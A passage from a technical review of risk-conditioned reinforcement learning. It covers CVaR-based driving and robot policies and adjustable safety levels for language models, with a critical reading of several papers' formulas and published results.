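In their 2019 driving simulations, Tang and colleagues drew α uniformly for each episode, from 0.01 up to 1, and stored it in the replay buffer. The simulated cars had to turn left across traffic or merge into it. The critic assumed that the return follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, so it had to predict only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. CVaR then has a simple formula:

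CVaR(α) = μ − σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is its cumulative probability. *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty* (2024) gives the formula in this form. *TRC* (2023), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, uses a plus sign instead because it averages costs rather than returns.

The formula takes little computation at any α, but the distribution of returns is far from a bell curve when it includes a rare collision. At the junction, going has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 13.1, and creeping has a mean of 6.43 and a standard deviation of about 5.7. At α = 0.5, the formula gives going a value of −3.4 and creeping 1.9, but the true values are 4 and 5.86. A vehicle with this critic would choose to wait at any α below about 0.86, whereas under the exact calculation it would start creeping at 0.285.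 In the extreme tail, the formula's values are too high instead of too low. At α = 0.05 it gives going a value of −20, although every outcome in the worst twentieth is a collision with a return of −50.

A second problem is that Tang and colleagues print the coefficient on σ as φ(α)/Φ(α), using α where the formula needs Φ⁻¹(α). The difference is large at both ends of the range of α.

| α | Correct coefficient | Printed coefficient | CVaR level that the printed coefficient really gives |
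|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

The last column follows because the printed expression is the correct coefficient for level Φ(α) rather than α. A program that used it would map α values from 0 to 1 to true levels between 0.5 and 0.84, so it would offer neither strong caution nor risk-neutrality. At the junction, a vehicle with a bell-curve critic and this coefficient would wait at every setting. The printed text doesn't show which version the code used, so it is safest to read the α values in the results only as an ordering from cautious to bold.

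The policy did respond to that ordering. When the merging traffic was denser and faster, it collided in only 0–1% of episodes at α = 0.02. But it also merged successfully in only 1–7% of them. In more than 90% of episodes it neither crashed nor merged, so the collision rate alone would be a misleading measure of how well it drove.

At α = 1 the policy had a different problem. It collided in 15% of left turns under the training conditions, while a plain risk-neutral agent had no collisions. Both should have been maximising the mean return, so a perfect conditioned policy would have done as well as the plain agent. The bell curve doesn't explain the collisions, because at α = 1 the correct score is just the mean, and the misprinted coefficient would, if anything, have added caution. The remaining explanations are that all the settings shared one network, or that the two training methods differed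 in some other way.

The theory behind the method also has a gap. Tang and colleagues' proof for the policy update assumes that taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, which isn't true of traffic.

### Quantiles and a wheeled robot

Choi and colleagues dropped the assumption of a normal distribution. Their critic takes a level u between 0 and 1 and predicts the quantile q(u), so it can represent a distribution of any shape, including one with a separate peak for collisions.

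The critic learns each quantile from lopsided corrections. If a return is above the current estimate of q(u), the program pushes the estimate up with a weight of u, and if it is below, the program pushes the estimate down with a weight of 1 − u. Suppose the critic is learning the returns for going at the junction, and its estimates are somewhere between −50 and 10. For u = 0.02, the average upward push is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 and the average downward push is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, so the estimate sinks to −50. For u = 0.1, the pushes are 0.095 up and 0.045 down, so the estimate rises to 10. Both are the correct quantiles. (The actual method shrinks the push when the error is small, which makes training steadier.)

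A robot knows the full return only when an episode ends, so the critic learns from its own predictions for the next step. The target for q(u) is the reward just received plus γ times a quantile predicted for the next state and action. The program draws 16 levels for the prediction and 16 for the target, and compares every prediction with every target. To get CVaR, it draws more levels between 0 and 1, multiplies each by α so that they cover only the worst fraction α of returns, and averages the quantiles at those levels.

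If α were simply added to the network's input, it could easily have too little effect, because an observation in this task already has 190 numbers, 180 of them distances to nearby obstacles. Choi and colleagues instead expand α into 64 numbers, cos(πα), cos(2πα) and so on up to cos(64πα). A layer of the network turns these into 128 multipliers, one for each of the 128 numbers that summarise what the robot has observed. Changing α can therefore amplify or suppress parts of that summary. The critic receives α in the same way, mixed with the quantile level.

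Because cosines repeat, this design can encode two different risk settings identically. Choi and colleagues trained a second agent with the power-law measure, whose parameter β ran from −2 to 0 (in the earlier notation, n = 1 − β, so n ran from 3 to 1). As printed, the formula gives the same 64 cosines at β = −0.5 and β = −1.5, so the network could not have distinguished n = 1.5 from n = 2.5. The measured results at those two settings differ by more than chance would easily produce, which suggests that the code rescaled β first. Mapping any setting to the range from 0 to 1 before taking cosines avoids the problem.

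The robot had to drive through a series of waypoints without hitting anything. It lost 10 points for a collision and earned 10 for reaching the goal. Training took 5,000 simulated episodes in 500 different layouts, and the test used 500 episodes in 50 new layouts. To make the robot's situation uncertain, the researchers restricted its sensors in two ways. The "narrow" version covered only a wedge of a little under 90 degrees ahead, and the "sparse" version covered all directions but only along 18 thin beams.

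The table gives the average collisions and reward per episode for the agent that redraws α when it reuses data. It also includes an ordinary risk-neutral agent and an agent conditioned on a weight that multiplied the collision penalty.

| Agent | Setting | Collisions, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, narrow | Reward, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on α | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 404 | 488 |
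| Conditioned on α | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 451 | 512 |
| Conditioned on α | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 452 | 508 |
| Conditioned on α | 1 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 459 | 505 |
| Conditioned on penalty weight | 2 | 1.58 | 0.81 | 488 | 506 |
| Conditioned on penalty weight | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 492 | 492 |
| Conditioned on penalty weight | 1 | 1.60 | 1.23 | 494 | 491 |
| Risk-neutral, no setting | – | 1.76 | 1.62 | 477 | 492 |

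With sparse sensors, collisions fell at every step towards caution. With narrow sensors, they fell until α = 0.5. The small rise at 0.25 could be due to chance, because collisions varied greatly between episodes. The last step also lowered the average reward from 451 to 404, so an operator of the narrow-sensor robot would have had no reason to go below 0.5.

Changing the penalty weight appears to have much less effect by comparison. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that distributional methods can do more than a higher penalty, but part of the gap has another cause. At α = 1, where the conditioned agent should be risk-neutral, it still collided less than the ordinary risk-neutral agent (1.15 times versus 1.76). Its distributional critic or its more varied training must have helped apart from any caution, and the penalty-weight agent had no distributional critic. The two settings also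 covered different ranges. Lowering α to 0.25 can give the worst outcomes four times their normal weight, while the largest penalty weight only doubled the penalty.

It is fairer to compare α = 0.5 with a penalty weight of 2, since both can double the influence of a rare collision. With narrow sensors, halving α cut collisions by 49%, while doubling the penalty cut them by 1%. With sparse sensors, the reductions were 47% and 34%. Halving α still had the stronger effect in both cases, but doubling the penalty clearly helped with sparse sensors.

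Choi and colleagues then put the agents on a real robot in an office and ran each setting once in each direction along a 53.7-metre course. The ordinary risk-neutral agent collided five times in its two runs. The conditioned agent had no collisions at α = 0.25 and one at α = 0.75, and took 107 to 114 seconds at either setting. The runs show that the policy works outside the simulator, but two per setting are too few to show much about how collisions depend on α.

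### Reusing old data at a new setting

Choi and colleagues also compared the two ways of handling α in the replay buffer. One agent kept the α that had been in force when each record was made, and the other drew a new α each time it replayed a record. Redrawing may train the policy at α = 0.2 on a manoeuvre that the robot performed at α = 0.9. This is valid because the world's response to an action doesn't depend on the α in the robot's input. The agent can therefore use any record to estimate the returns that would follow if the robot took the same action, arrived in the same state and continued at α = 0.2 or any other setting.

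For comparison, the researchers trained specialist policies at two settings of each risk measure. These are the averages over the four settings.

| Training | Collisions, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, narrow | Reward, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialist policies | 0.91 | 0.68 | 425 | 493 |
| Conditioned, stored settings | 0.95 | 0.44 | 450 | 498 |
| Conditioned, redrawn settings | 0.64 | 0.26 | 470 | 488 |

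Redrawing gave the fewest collisions with both sensors. It made an especially large difference at α = 1 with narrow sensors, where the agent with redrawn settings earned an average reward of 459, compared with 298 for the agent with stored settings.

Redrawing the setting for stored experience depends on the setting affecting nothing except the robot's choices. If the setting is a penalty weight, the program must also recompute each stored reward, as in Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel's method. If it is a harm budget that shrinks during the episode, the program must calculate how much of the new budget would have been left at each stored step. Redrawing also can't supply experience that nobody collected. If the robot never takes a quiet side route when driving boldly, a cautious policy won't learn to use that route from records of bold driving.

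### Drawing whole risk measures

Choi and colleagues trained a separate network for each family of risk measures, so CVaR and the power law needed two agents. In *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo, Park and Woo (2024) wanted one agent to accept any weighting of the quantiles. This is difficult because a weighting is a whole curve, and there is no obvious way to sample curves at random or feed them to a network.

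They trained a second network, the risk proposal network, to do both jobs. One half compresses a curve into a short list of numbers, and the other half rebuilds the curve from the list. During training, a further network compares these lists with uniform random numbers and pushes the lists to resemble them, so a list drawn at random decodes into a usable risk measure. The program draws one list as the risk setting for each episode and another for the updates, much as Choi and colleagues redraw α. After training, the operator supplies a risk measure, and the network compresses it into the list that the policy takes as input.

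One number in the list is the average quantile level that the measure uses, which is 0.5 for a risk-neutral measure and α/2 for CVaR. Yoo and colleagues cap this number during training because very optimistic measures can cause instability.

The proposal network must also predict quantiles in increasing order. Without this constraint, it can put the 10% quantile above the 20% quantile, which is impossible, and a risk measure computed from these predictions weights the wrong outcomes. Yoo and colleagues use layers that can only produce increasing quantiles. They tested the layers on a one-step problem in which the safest action always returns −1, while the boldest returns 12.5 on average but −12.5 at worst. The agent was accurate only at the risk-neutral setting without these layers, and adding them reduced its errors at all three settings tested.

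In the main experiments, Yoo and colleagues compared their policy with specialists they had trained for the measure being tested. Each score is the return weighted by that measure.

| Task | Conditioned agent's score relative to the specialists |
|---|---|
| Simulated stock trading, calmer market | 4% to 54% higher |
| Simulated stock trading, volatile market | 7% lower to 47% higher, except at CVaR 0.5, where the specialist had an unusual score |
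| Simulated toy-car driving from camera images | 16% to 54% higher |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner | About 24% lower |
| Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker | About 53% higher |

It is surprising that a policy trained across random settings beats policies trained for a single setting on the measures those policies were trained for. Yoo and colleagues think the random settings make the agent explore. A policy that is cautious throughout training may never discover a good manoeuvre that looks dangerous at first, whereas a conditioned policy tries it at a bold setting and can then use the data at a cautious one. This would also explain the HalfCheetah result, since by their analysis exploration matters least there and the random settings act mainly as noise. Their version of Choi and colleagues' agent showed the same pattern on HalfCheetah and the walker, so the proposal network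 probably isn't responsible.

In the driving results, Choi and colleagues' method and the specialists scored about the same for the same risk measure, but their collision rates differed greatly, so similar scores do not imply similar safety.

### A walking robot that learns from fresh data

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. They built on proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from fresh data, so they did not have to choose between storing risk settings and redrawing them. The program randomly draws both the risk setting and the commanded walking speed, and the policy receives both as part of the operator's instructions.

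Schneider and colleagues used Wang's measure with θ between −1.5 and 1.5. A 5% chance of a fall counts as 44% at θ = 1.5 and as less than 0.1% at θ = −1.5. A version trained with CVaR earned the lowest return of the variants they compared. They suggest that CVaR makes training less stable because it ignores part of the return distribution.

The policy update differs from the one in the wheeled robot in a way that changes what the setting means. Choi and colleagues' critic predicts returns for a state and an action, so the risk measure applies directly to the gamble that the action involves. Schneider and colleagues' critic predicts returns for a state only. The program judges an action by whether things then went better than expected:

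δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the Wang score of the returns predicted from state s, and s′ is the next state. The program takes an ordinary average of these errors, so chance events resolved between s and s′ are weighted by their true probabilities. If the next state always showed whether the vehicle at the junction had crashed, this method would train it to go at every θ. The method instead discourages entering states from which things might still go wrong, such as balancing on top of a barrier. That suits a walking robot, whose falls usually develop over many steps, but it differs from the caution measured by CVaR of the whole return.

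In a simulated obstacle course, the policy on a cautious setting walked slowly down a steep staircase without falling, but did not try to climb a 55-centimetre barrier or step down into an 85-centimetre pit. On a risk-seeking setting, it tried every obstacle. It usually got over the barrier, but fell on most of its trips down the stairs and often crashed in the pit.

Schneider and colleagues also tried to get the same effect by changing the reward in two ways. In one version, they multiplied the reward for following the speed command by a random factor between 0 and 2. This produced behavior ranging from cautious to bold, but the robot learned to stand still when the factor was 0. Both reward-based versions earned clearly lower returns than the distributional version, although the researchers were able to train each version only once.

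On the real robot, they commanded ANYmal to walk up a step at 1.2 metres per second.

| Step | Risk setting | Refused | Tried and failed | Climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 cm | Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 27 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 41 cm | Cautious | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Neutral | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 7 | 0 |

(These counts come from the published percentages, which fit eight tries at the lower step and seven at the higher one. The paper's text has the numbers the other way round, and its results label the cautious setting −1.5, although the formula makes positive values cautious.)

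No policy could climb the high step, and the cautious policy mostly did not try, as an operator would want. At the low step, however, the cautious policy failed four times in eight and the risk-seeking policy three times, perhaps because a hesitant climb is more likely to stall. With so few tries, the difference could easily be chance. Still, the risk setting seems to control how readily the robot attempts a step, and whether caution prevents failures depends on the step.

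### Copying the policy into a robot with a camera

All of these walking and driving policies need to run on a real machine's sensors, and learning from camera images by trial and error is slow. Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, divided the work in two. They simulated a Toyota robot with a wheeled base and one arm, and gave it two tasks: reaching a target among obstacles, one of which moved at random, and picking up a cube from a table.

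First they trained a teacher policy with Schneider and colleagues' method. The teacher receives perfect measurements of the surrounding surfaces, which only a simulator can supply, so it can train in 4,096 simulated worlds at once. The program draws θ uniformly between −1 and 1 for Wang's measure, or α between 0.01 and 1 for CVaR.

Groom and colleagues then trained a student policy that uses an 87-by-58-pixel depth camera. The student receives the same risk setting as the teacher and learns to reproduce its actions. For the first 600 episodes, the teacher drives while the student adapts its image-processing layers. After that, the student drives and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state, so the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes. When they tried to train a depth-camera policy directly on the navigation task, without a teacher, it failed to learn.

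The student reproduced the teacher's response to the risk setting fairly well. In navigation, the gap between their rewards stayed roughly constant across settings, at least for the heavily weighted parts of the reward. Success rates were comparable to those of risk-neutral policies. In 800 attempts at one difficult pick, with the cube far back on the table, the cautious settings did better in the worst fifth of attempts. The risk-seeking settings had a higher average return because the robot grasped sooner and less carefully.

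The policy showed the intended caution or boldness less reliably at the ends of the range, θ = −1 and θ = 1, whereas Schneider and colleagues reported that their policy kept responding sensibly even beyond its training range. The problems were worse with CVaR. The teacher never learned the pick task with it, and in navigation the policy's performance collapsed below α = 0.05. The critic represents the return with 200 quantiles, so CVaR at 0.05 averages the lowest ten of them and CVaR at 0.01 only the lowest two. Those two quantiles depend on outcomes that are rare in training, and Groom and colleagues suspect that the resulting noise spoils the policy.

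Two design choices also weaken the link between the setting and the behaviour. The teacher's critic doesn't receive the setting, so it predicts a blend of the returns from all settings, and a cautious policy has to learn from worst cases that include the bold policies' accidents. The student, in turn, learns only to make its actions numerically close to the teacher's. An error of a given size counts the same whether it moves the arm through empty air or into the table, so the copying is risk-neutral even when the teacher's policy is risk-averse. Groom and colleagues propose fine-tuning the student on a risk-aware objective. They have not yet tested the policies on a real robot.

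### What sharing one network costs

A risk-conditioned policy could perform worse than specialists because one network must learn many behaviours from the same amount of training. In experiments so far, it has been only slightly worse on average, and sometimes better. Choi and colleagues gave each agent 100,000 updates, so their conditioned agent trained no longer than a single specialist, yet it had fewer collisions on average than the four specialists. Yoo and colleagues found large differences, some favouring the conditioned policy and others the specialists. For language models, Liu and colleagues found that the shared model performed slightly worse than its specialists.

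There is some reason to doubt the apparent gains. In Choi and colleagues' tests with narrow sensors, the specialist trained at α = 0.25 averaged 1.05 collisions per episode, against 0.72 for the one trained at α = 0.75. The more cautious specialist should have collided less, so luck in training probably matters about as much as the setting does. Comparing four specialists with one conditioned agent doesn't remove the effect of that luck. On the office course, the specialists had no collisions in eight runs and the conditioned agents had two, although the specialist at α = 0.25 was also by far the slowest, at 141 and 128 seconds.

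An average over settings can also hide a poor result at one of them. Tang and colleagues' policy performed worst, relative to a separately trained agent, at α = 1. Groom and colleagues found that even at its neutral setting, a conditioned policy differs from one trained only to be neutral, because the other settings change which situations occur in training. Sharing one policy therefore changes the behaviour at every setting, for better or worse, and problems have appeared most often at the ends of the range.

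Sharing one network across risk settings saves more time when each training run is long. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a separate policy for a four-legged robot at each of several CVaR levels. Each run used 2,048 simulated robots and took about 15 minutes on one workstation, so five specialists would take about an hour and a quarter. With runs that short, someone who needs only "careful", "normal" and "fast" has little reason to share a network. A conditioned policy makes more sense when training takes days, when the operator wants to adjust the setting finely, or when learning a cautious policy requires bold exploration to discover what is possible. Even then, it is worth training one specialist at each end of the range, because only a comparison with these specialists shows how much performance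 is lost there by sharing a network.

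## Giving a language model a risk setting

A language model can also take a risk setting, but here the uncertainty comes from how the reply is generated. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one at random using these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different replies. A scoring model, a second network trained to rate text, gives each reply a number, and these numbers form the return distribution.

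In the junction example, the randomness came from other drivers, but here it comes only from sampling tokens. CVaR at α = 0.2 is therefore the average score of the worst-scoring fifth of replies the model might give to a prompt. It does not directly measure how bad a reply's consequences could be. Suppose a model always gives the same medical advice, which helps most readers but badly harms one in a thousand. Because the reply never varies, its CVaR is the same at every α, and the rare harm affects that value only as far as the scoring model accounts for it.

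### Fine-tuning at one level of caution

The usual way to fine-tune a language model on scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then raises the language model's average reward. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

Good replies can offset toxic ones in an average. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, therefore replaced the average with CVaR at one fixed α. Each update starts with a batch of prompts and one reply to each. Early updates use the whole batch, so that the model has enough good replies to learn from. Later updates drop the best-scoring replies, in a share that grows at a steady rate until only the worst fraction α remains.

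They tested this on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. In one task, the model had to finish a film review on a positive note. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. GPT-J, which they trained only once with each method, scored −1.51 after ordinary RLHF and −1.11 after the risk-averse version.

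Caution made the model slightly less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 44.3 with ordinary RLHF and 47.4 with the cautious version. But caution did not lower the average reward. When Chaudhary and colleagues reduced α from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward on 5,000 test samples rose from 1.57 to 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6.

### One model for many levels

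Changing α in that method means training again. Liu and colleagues instead trained one model to accept α as an input. For each prompt x and setting α, they maximise the CVaR at level α of

G = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x, α) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here r is the score of reply y, π is the model's probability of giving that reply, and π₀ is the starting model's probability. The second term is the penalty for drifting, with β set to 0.05.

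The two methods define the worst replies differently. Suppose half the prompts are hostile, with replies that score −3 or −1, and half are friendly, with replies that score 1 or 3. At α = 0.5, Chaudhary and colleagues' program learns from all the replies to hostile prompts and none of the replies to friendly ones. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR for each prompt separately, so their program concentrates on the −3 replies to hostile prompts and the 1 replies to friendly ones.

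To find the worst fraction, they use the formula for CVaR that contains a threshold η. A small network predicts η from the prompt and α. Training repeats these steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw eight prompts, and for each one draw α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
2. Give the model each prompt with its α, and generate 32 replies.
3. Compute G for every reply and predict the threshold for every prompt.
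4. Adjust the threshold. Each reply above it pushes it up by 1, and each reply below it pushes it down by 1/α − 1. At α = 0.1 the downward push is 9, so the threshold settles where a tenth of replies fall below it.
5. Adjust the model with proximal policy optimisation. All replies above the threshold get the same credit, however good they are. A reply below it loses 1/α times its shortfall, along with a small correction for the drift penalty.

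At α = 0.1, only about three of the 32 replies fall in the tail. Liu and colleagues want to prevent rare but severe harms, but a reply that turns up one time in ten is not rare. Targeting rarer replies would require a much smaller α, and therefore many more replies per prompt.

They compared three ways of supplying α:

- **Prompt text.** A short instruction before the prompt states α and explains that a lower value means stricter safety.
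- **Final layer.** The last layer of the network turns its internal summary of the text into a score for each token. The method adds five small corrections to this layer's weights. A gating network converts α into five shares that sum to 1, and each share sets how much of one correction to apply.
- **Attention parameters.** Attention layers let the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The method mixes five corrections in the same way inside each of these layers, so α affects the computation from an early stage.

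Both ways of changing the weights gave better results than putting the risk setting in the prompt, even though the prompt version was also trained. Changing the attention weights worked slightly better than changing the final layer, so the other experiments used that method. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it added 0.7% to the parameter count and 25% to the time per update.

### An ideal model would ignore α

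Surprisingly, the same policy maximizes this objective at every risk setting. The average of G is highest when the model gives each reply with a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r/β), which is the standard solution for ordinary RLHF. Under this policy, G is the same for every reply because the penalty cancels the differences in score. The average over the worst tenth of replies therefore equals the average over all replies, and CVaR equals the mean at every α. Since CVaR can never exceed the mean, and no other policy has a higher mean, no other policy has a higher CVaR at any α.

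If two replies have scores of 1 and 0 and are equally likely at the start, and β = 1, the ideal model gives the good reply 73% of the time, and G is 0.62 for both. For a model that gave the good reply 90% of the time, G would be 0.41 for the good reply and 1.61 for the bad one. The bad reply would no longer count as a bad outcome, because the penalty term becomes a bonus for any reply that is less likely than it was at the start.

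A real network with small corrections and limited training doesn't reach this ideal, and it may reduce some mistakes before others. The trained model's response to α must come from those limits, so a larger or longer-trained model might respond less. Applying CVaR to the score alone and then subtracting the average drift penalty would avoid the problem, because the best policy would then depend on α.

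### A bound for settings between the trained ones

Training uses five values of α, but an operator may want 0.37. Liu and colleagues prove that at any setting within the trained range, the model's CVaR falls short of the best achievable by at most

ε + 2Lh.

The shortfall at the trained settings is at most ε, and h is the largest gap between neighbouring trained settings, 0.2 in this case. L limits how fast CVaR can change with α:

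L = (R + βM + RM/2) / α_min.

R is the width of the range of values G can take, α_min is the lowest setting, and M is the fastest rate at which the log-probability of any reply can change with α. The proof assumes that R and M are finite. A finite M rules out abrupt switches like those at the junction, but M can still be large for long replies because small changes at each token add up.

The bound gives no guarantee for the grid they used. Even if M were zero, L would be R/0.1 = 10R and 2Lh would be 4R, but the shortfall can't exceed R. The trained settings would have to be less than 0.05 apart for the bound to be informative. The value of ε is also unknown, since the proof that training converges doesn't show that it converges to the best policy. Evidence about the settings in between has to come from experiments.

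### Results at settings the model had not seen

Liu and colleagues used three tasks, all scored so that higher is better. Safe-RLHF contains prompts that invite harmful replies, and a cost model rates the harm. In IMDB, the model must write positive endings to film reviews, and the score is a classifier's probability of positive sentiment. In RealToxicityPrompts, the model must continue text without toxic language, and the score is minus the probability of toxicity.

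The tests used α values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. For each prompt, the model generated 64 replies, and the researchers averaged the worst fraction α of the scores. The table shows results for Pythia-70M at α values of 0.2 and 0.8. The specialists come from Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

| Model | Safe-RLHF, 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, 0.8 | IMDB, 0.2 | IMDB, 0.8 | Toxicity, 0.2 | Toxicity, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
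| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| Untrained, α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 | −0.390 | −0.280 |
| Specialist trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Specialist trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Specialist trained at the test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
| Single conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

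The single model nearly matches a specialist trained for each test level. It also does about as well as choosing the best of the five specialists trained at 0.1 to 0.9, so its advantage over them is mainly having only one model to train and store.

The gap between 0.98 and 8.54 is weak evidence of how well prompts control a model, because only one of the two models was trained. Scores also rise as α goes from 0.2 to 0.8 in every row, including the one for the untrained model that never receives α. Averaging over more of the replies includes better ones, which raises the score by itself.

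In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report a better test of control, in which they varied the α given to the model but always scored the worst fifth of its replies.

| α given to the model | Safe-RLHF | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8.42 | 0.65 | −0.106 |
| 0.22 | 8.48 | 0.65 | −0.108 |
| 0.34 | 7.12 | 0.58 | −0.123 |
| 0.46 | 6.12 | 0.50 | −0.156 |

The setting clearly works. It makes almost no difference below about 0.22, and above that the worst replies get steadily worse as α rises.

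Liu and colleagues also varied the number of corrections in the attention layers, and the version with only one shows how the model performs without a working risk setting. The shares must sum to 1, so the single correction always had a share of 1 and α could not affect the replies. On Safe-RLHF, this version scored 7.34 at 0.2 and 8.68 at 0.8, well below the full model, but it also had only a fifth of the added parameters.

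Mixing two specialists is no substitute either. One baseline averaged, at each token, the scores from the specialists on either side of the requested α. It got 7.20 on Safe-RLHF at α = 0.2. This method can make balanced replies rare. For example, if one specialist gives three possible replies (safe, balanced and unsafe) probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and the other gives them 1%, 1% and 98%, an equal mix produces the balanced reply only about 5% of the time, with the rest split equally between safe and unsafe.

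### Does anyone need the higher settings?

On Safe-RLHF, the specialist trained at α = 0.1 scores 9.14 when judged at α = 0.8, against 9.19 for the single model. The standard deviation across five training runs is about 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance. The toxicity result is similar, at −0.086 against −0.083. An operator could use the cautious specialist for everything and lose almost nothing on these scores, while raising α makes the worst replies much worse.

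The case for an adjustable setting is stronger on IMDB, where the single model scores 0.90 at the 0.8 level and the cautious specialist scores 0.79. But the standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.25, so even this gap is uncertain.

This result is unsurprising because the Safe-RLHF score measures only harm, so a model loses no points for caution. Liu and colleagues argue that too much caution can reduce helpfulness and diversity, but they measured neither. They also used another language model, Gemma 4, to judge the replies, but only for safety. Without a measure of helpfulness, the experiments can't show what an operator gains by choosing a higher α.

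The sample replies suggest the gain may be small. Asked how to poison a boss, the model refuses at all four test settings. At α = 0.2 it suggests talking to the boss or looking for another job. At 0.8 it refuses, then recommends that any attempt be supervised by a licensed professional. The higher setting produces a worse refusal and no extra help for anyone with a legitimate question.

### Irregularities in the published scores

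Some of the specialists' scores can't be correct as described. On IMDB, the specialist trained at 0.9 averages 0.69 over the worst three fifths of its replies and 0.89 over the worst four fifths. The additional fifth would have to average 1.49, but the score is described as a probability, which can't exceed 1. The figures for different test levels may come from different runs, or the score may not be a probability.

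The results for larger models raise a further doubt. The 60 specialist scores for Pythia-2.8B are all higher than those for Pythia-70M by exactly 0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on toxicity. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from a different family, on Safe-RLHF. Of its 20 specialist scores, 18 are exactly 0.11 above those of Pythia-70M, and the other two are 0.12 above. Separately trained models are very unlikely to differ so regularly. An error in compiling the tables could explain this pattern.

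The single model's scores do not follow this pattern. Its close match with the specialists is provisional until someone repeats the work using the code Liu and colleagues have released. Results from the larger models add little support for the match.

### Deciding when to answer

Caution has an obvious cost when a model has to decide whether to answer a factual question. A model that often declines makes fewer mistakes but also leaves more questions unanswered. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to make this choice adjustable. The prompt states a confidence threshold t and the scoring rule: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. If the model is right with probability p, the average score for answering is

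p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The threshold therefore acts as a penalty weight. A mistake costs 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

The training program drew a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 for each example and stated it in the prompt. In preliminary experiments, the threshold had little effect on how often the model refused or made mistakes. Mistakes became rarer during training, so the model learned something about the task, but it didn't learn to use the threshold.

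*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites this failure and proposes RLEC, which trains a model to answer or abstain according to a stated confidence target. Other methods have the model report its confidence and leave the decision to an external rule. An operator can then adjust the threshold without changing the model, provided the reported confidence is accurate.

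### Other ways to choose a safety level

Several recent methods let an operator adjust safety after training without using CVaR.

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) replaces the number with a written description of the safety behaviour the operator wants. Authorised users put this description in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and training teaches the model to follow such descriptions. A description can specify which content is acceptable, which a single α can't. The evaluation counts both helpfulness and compliance with the description, so a model that refuses everything doesn't score well.

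*UpSafe°C* (2025) adds safety experts, extra parts of the network that specialise in safe replies. A "safety temperature" between 0 and 1 shifts processing from a general expert towards these safety experts. The tests cover harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and general ability, but the main comparison with other models uses only a temperature of 0.5. The temperature directly controls which experts the model uses, but its effect on the replies also depends on what the network has learned.

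*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a system that controls how a model generates text without changing its weights. InferenceGuard tracks a safety constraint as the reply grows, much as a controller with a harm budget tracks how much remains. In theory, the probability of a safe reply approaches one, but this requires solving the planning problem exactly. In practice, statistical guarantees for a chosen setting need separate testing.

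*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a different kind of risk, the model's attitude to risky options in a prompt. The researchers inferred this attitude from many repeated choices and matched it to patterns inside the network. From that match they built a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the network's internal activity. The vector changed the model's risky choices, its judgements of risk and the text it wrote about risk. A model made more averse to gambles this way won't necessarily give fewer harmful replies.

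| Method | What the operator chooses | How the choice reaches the model | Learned from many settings in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | α | Corrections to the weights | Yes |
| Confidence threshold | t | Prompt text | Yes, but it had little effect |
| Written safety description | Wanted behaviour, in words | System prompt | Yes |
| Safety temperature | A number from 0 to 1 | Choice of experts | No, it is applied after training |
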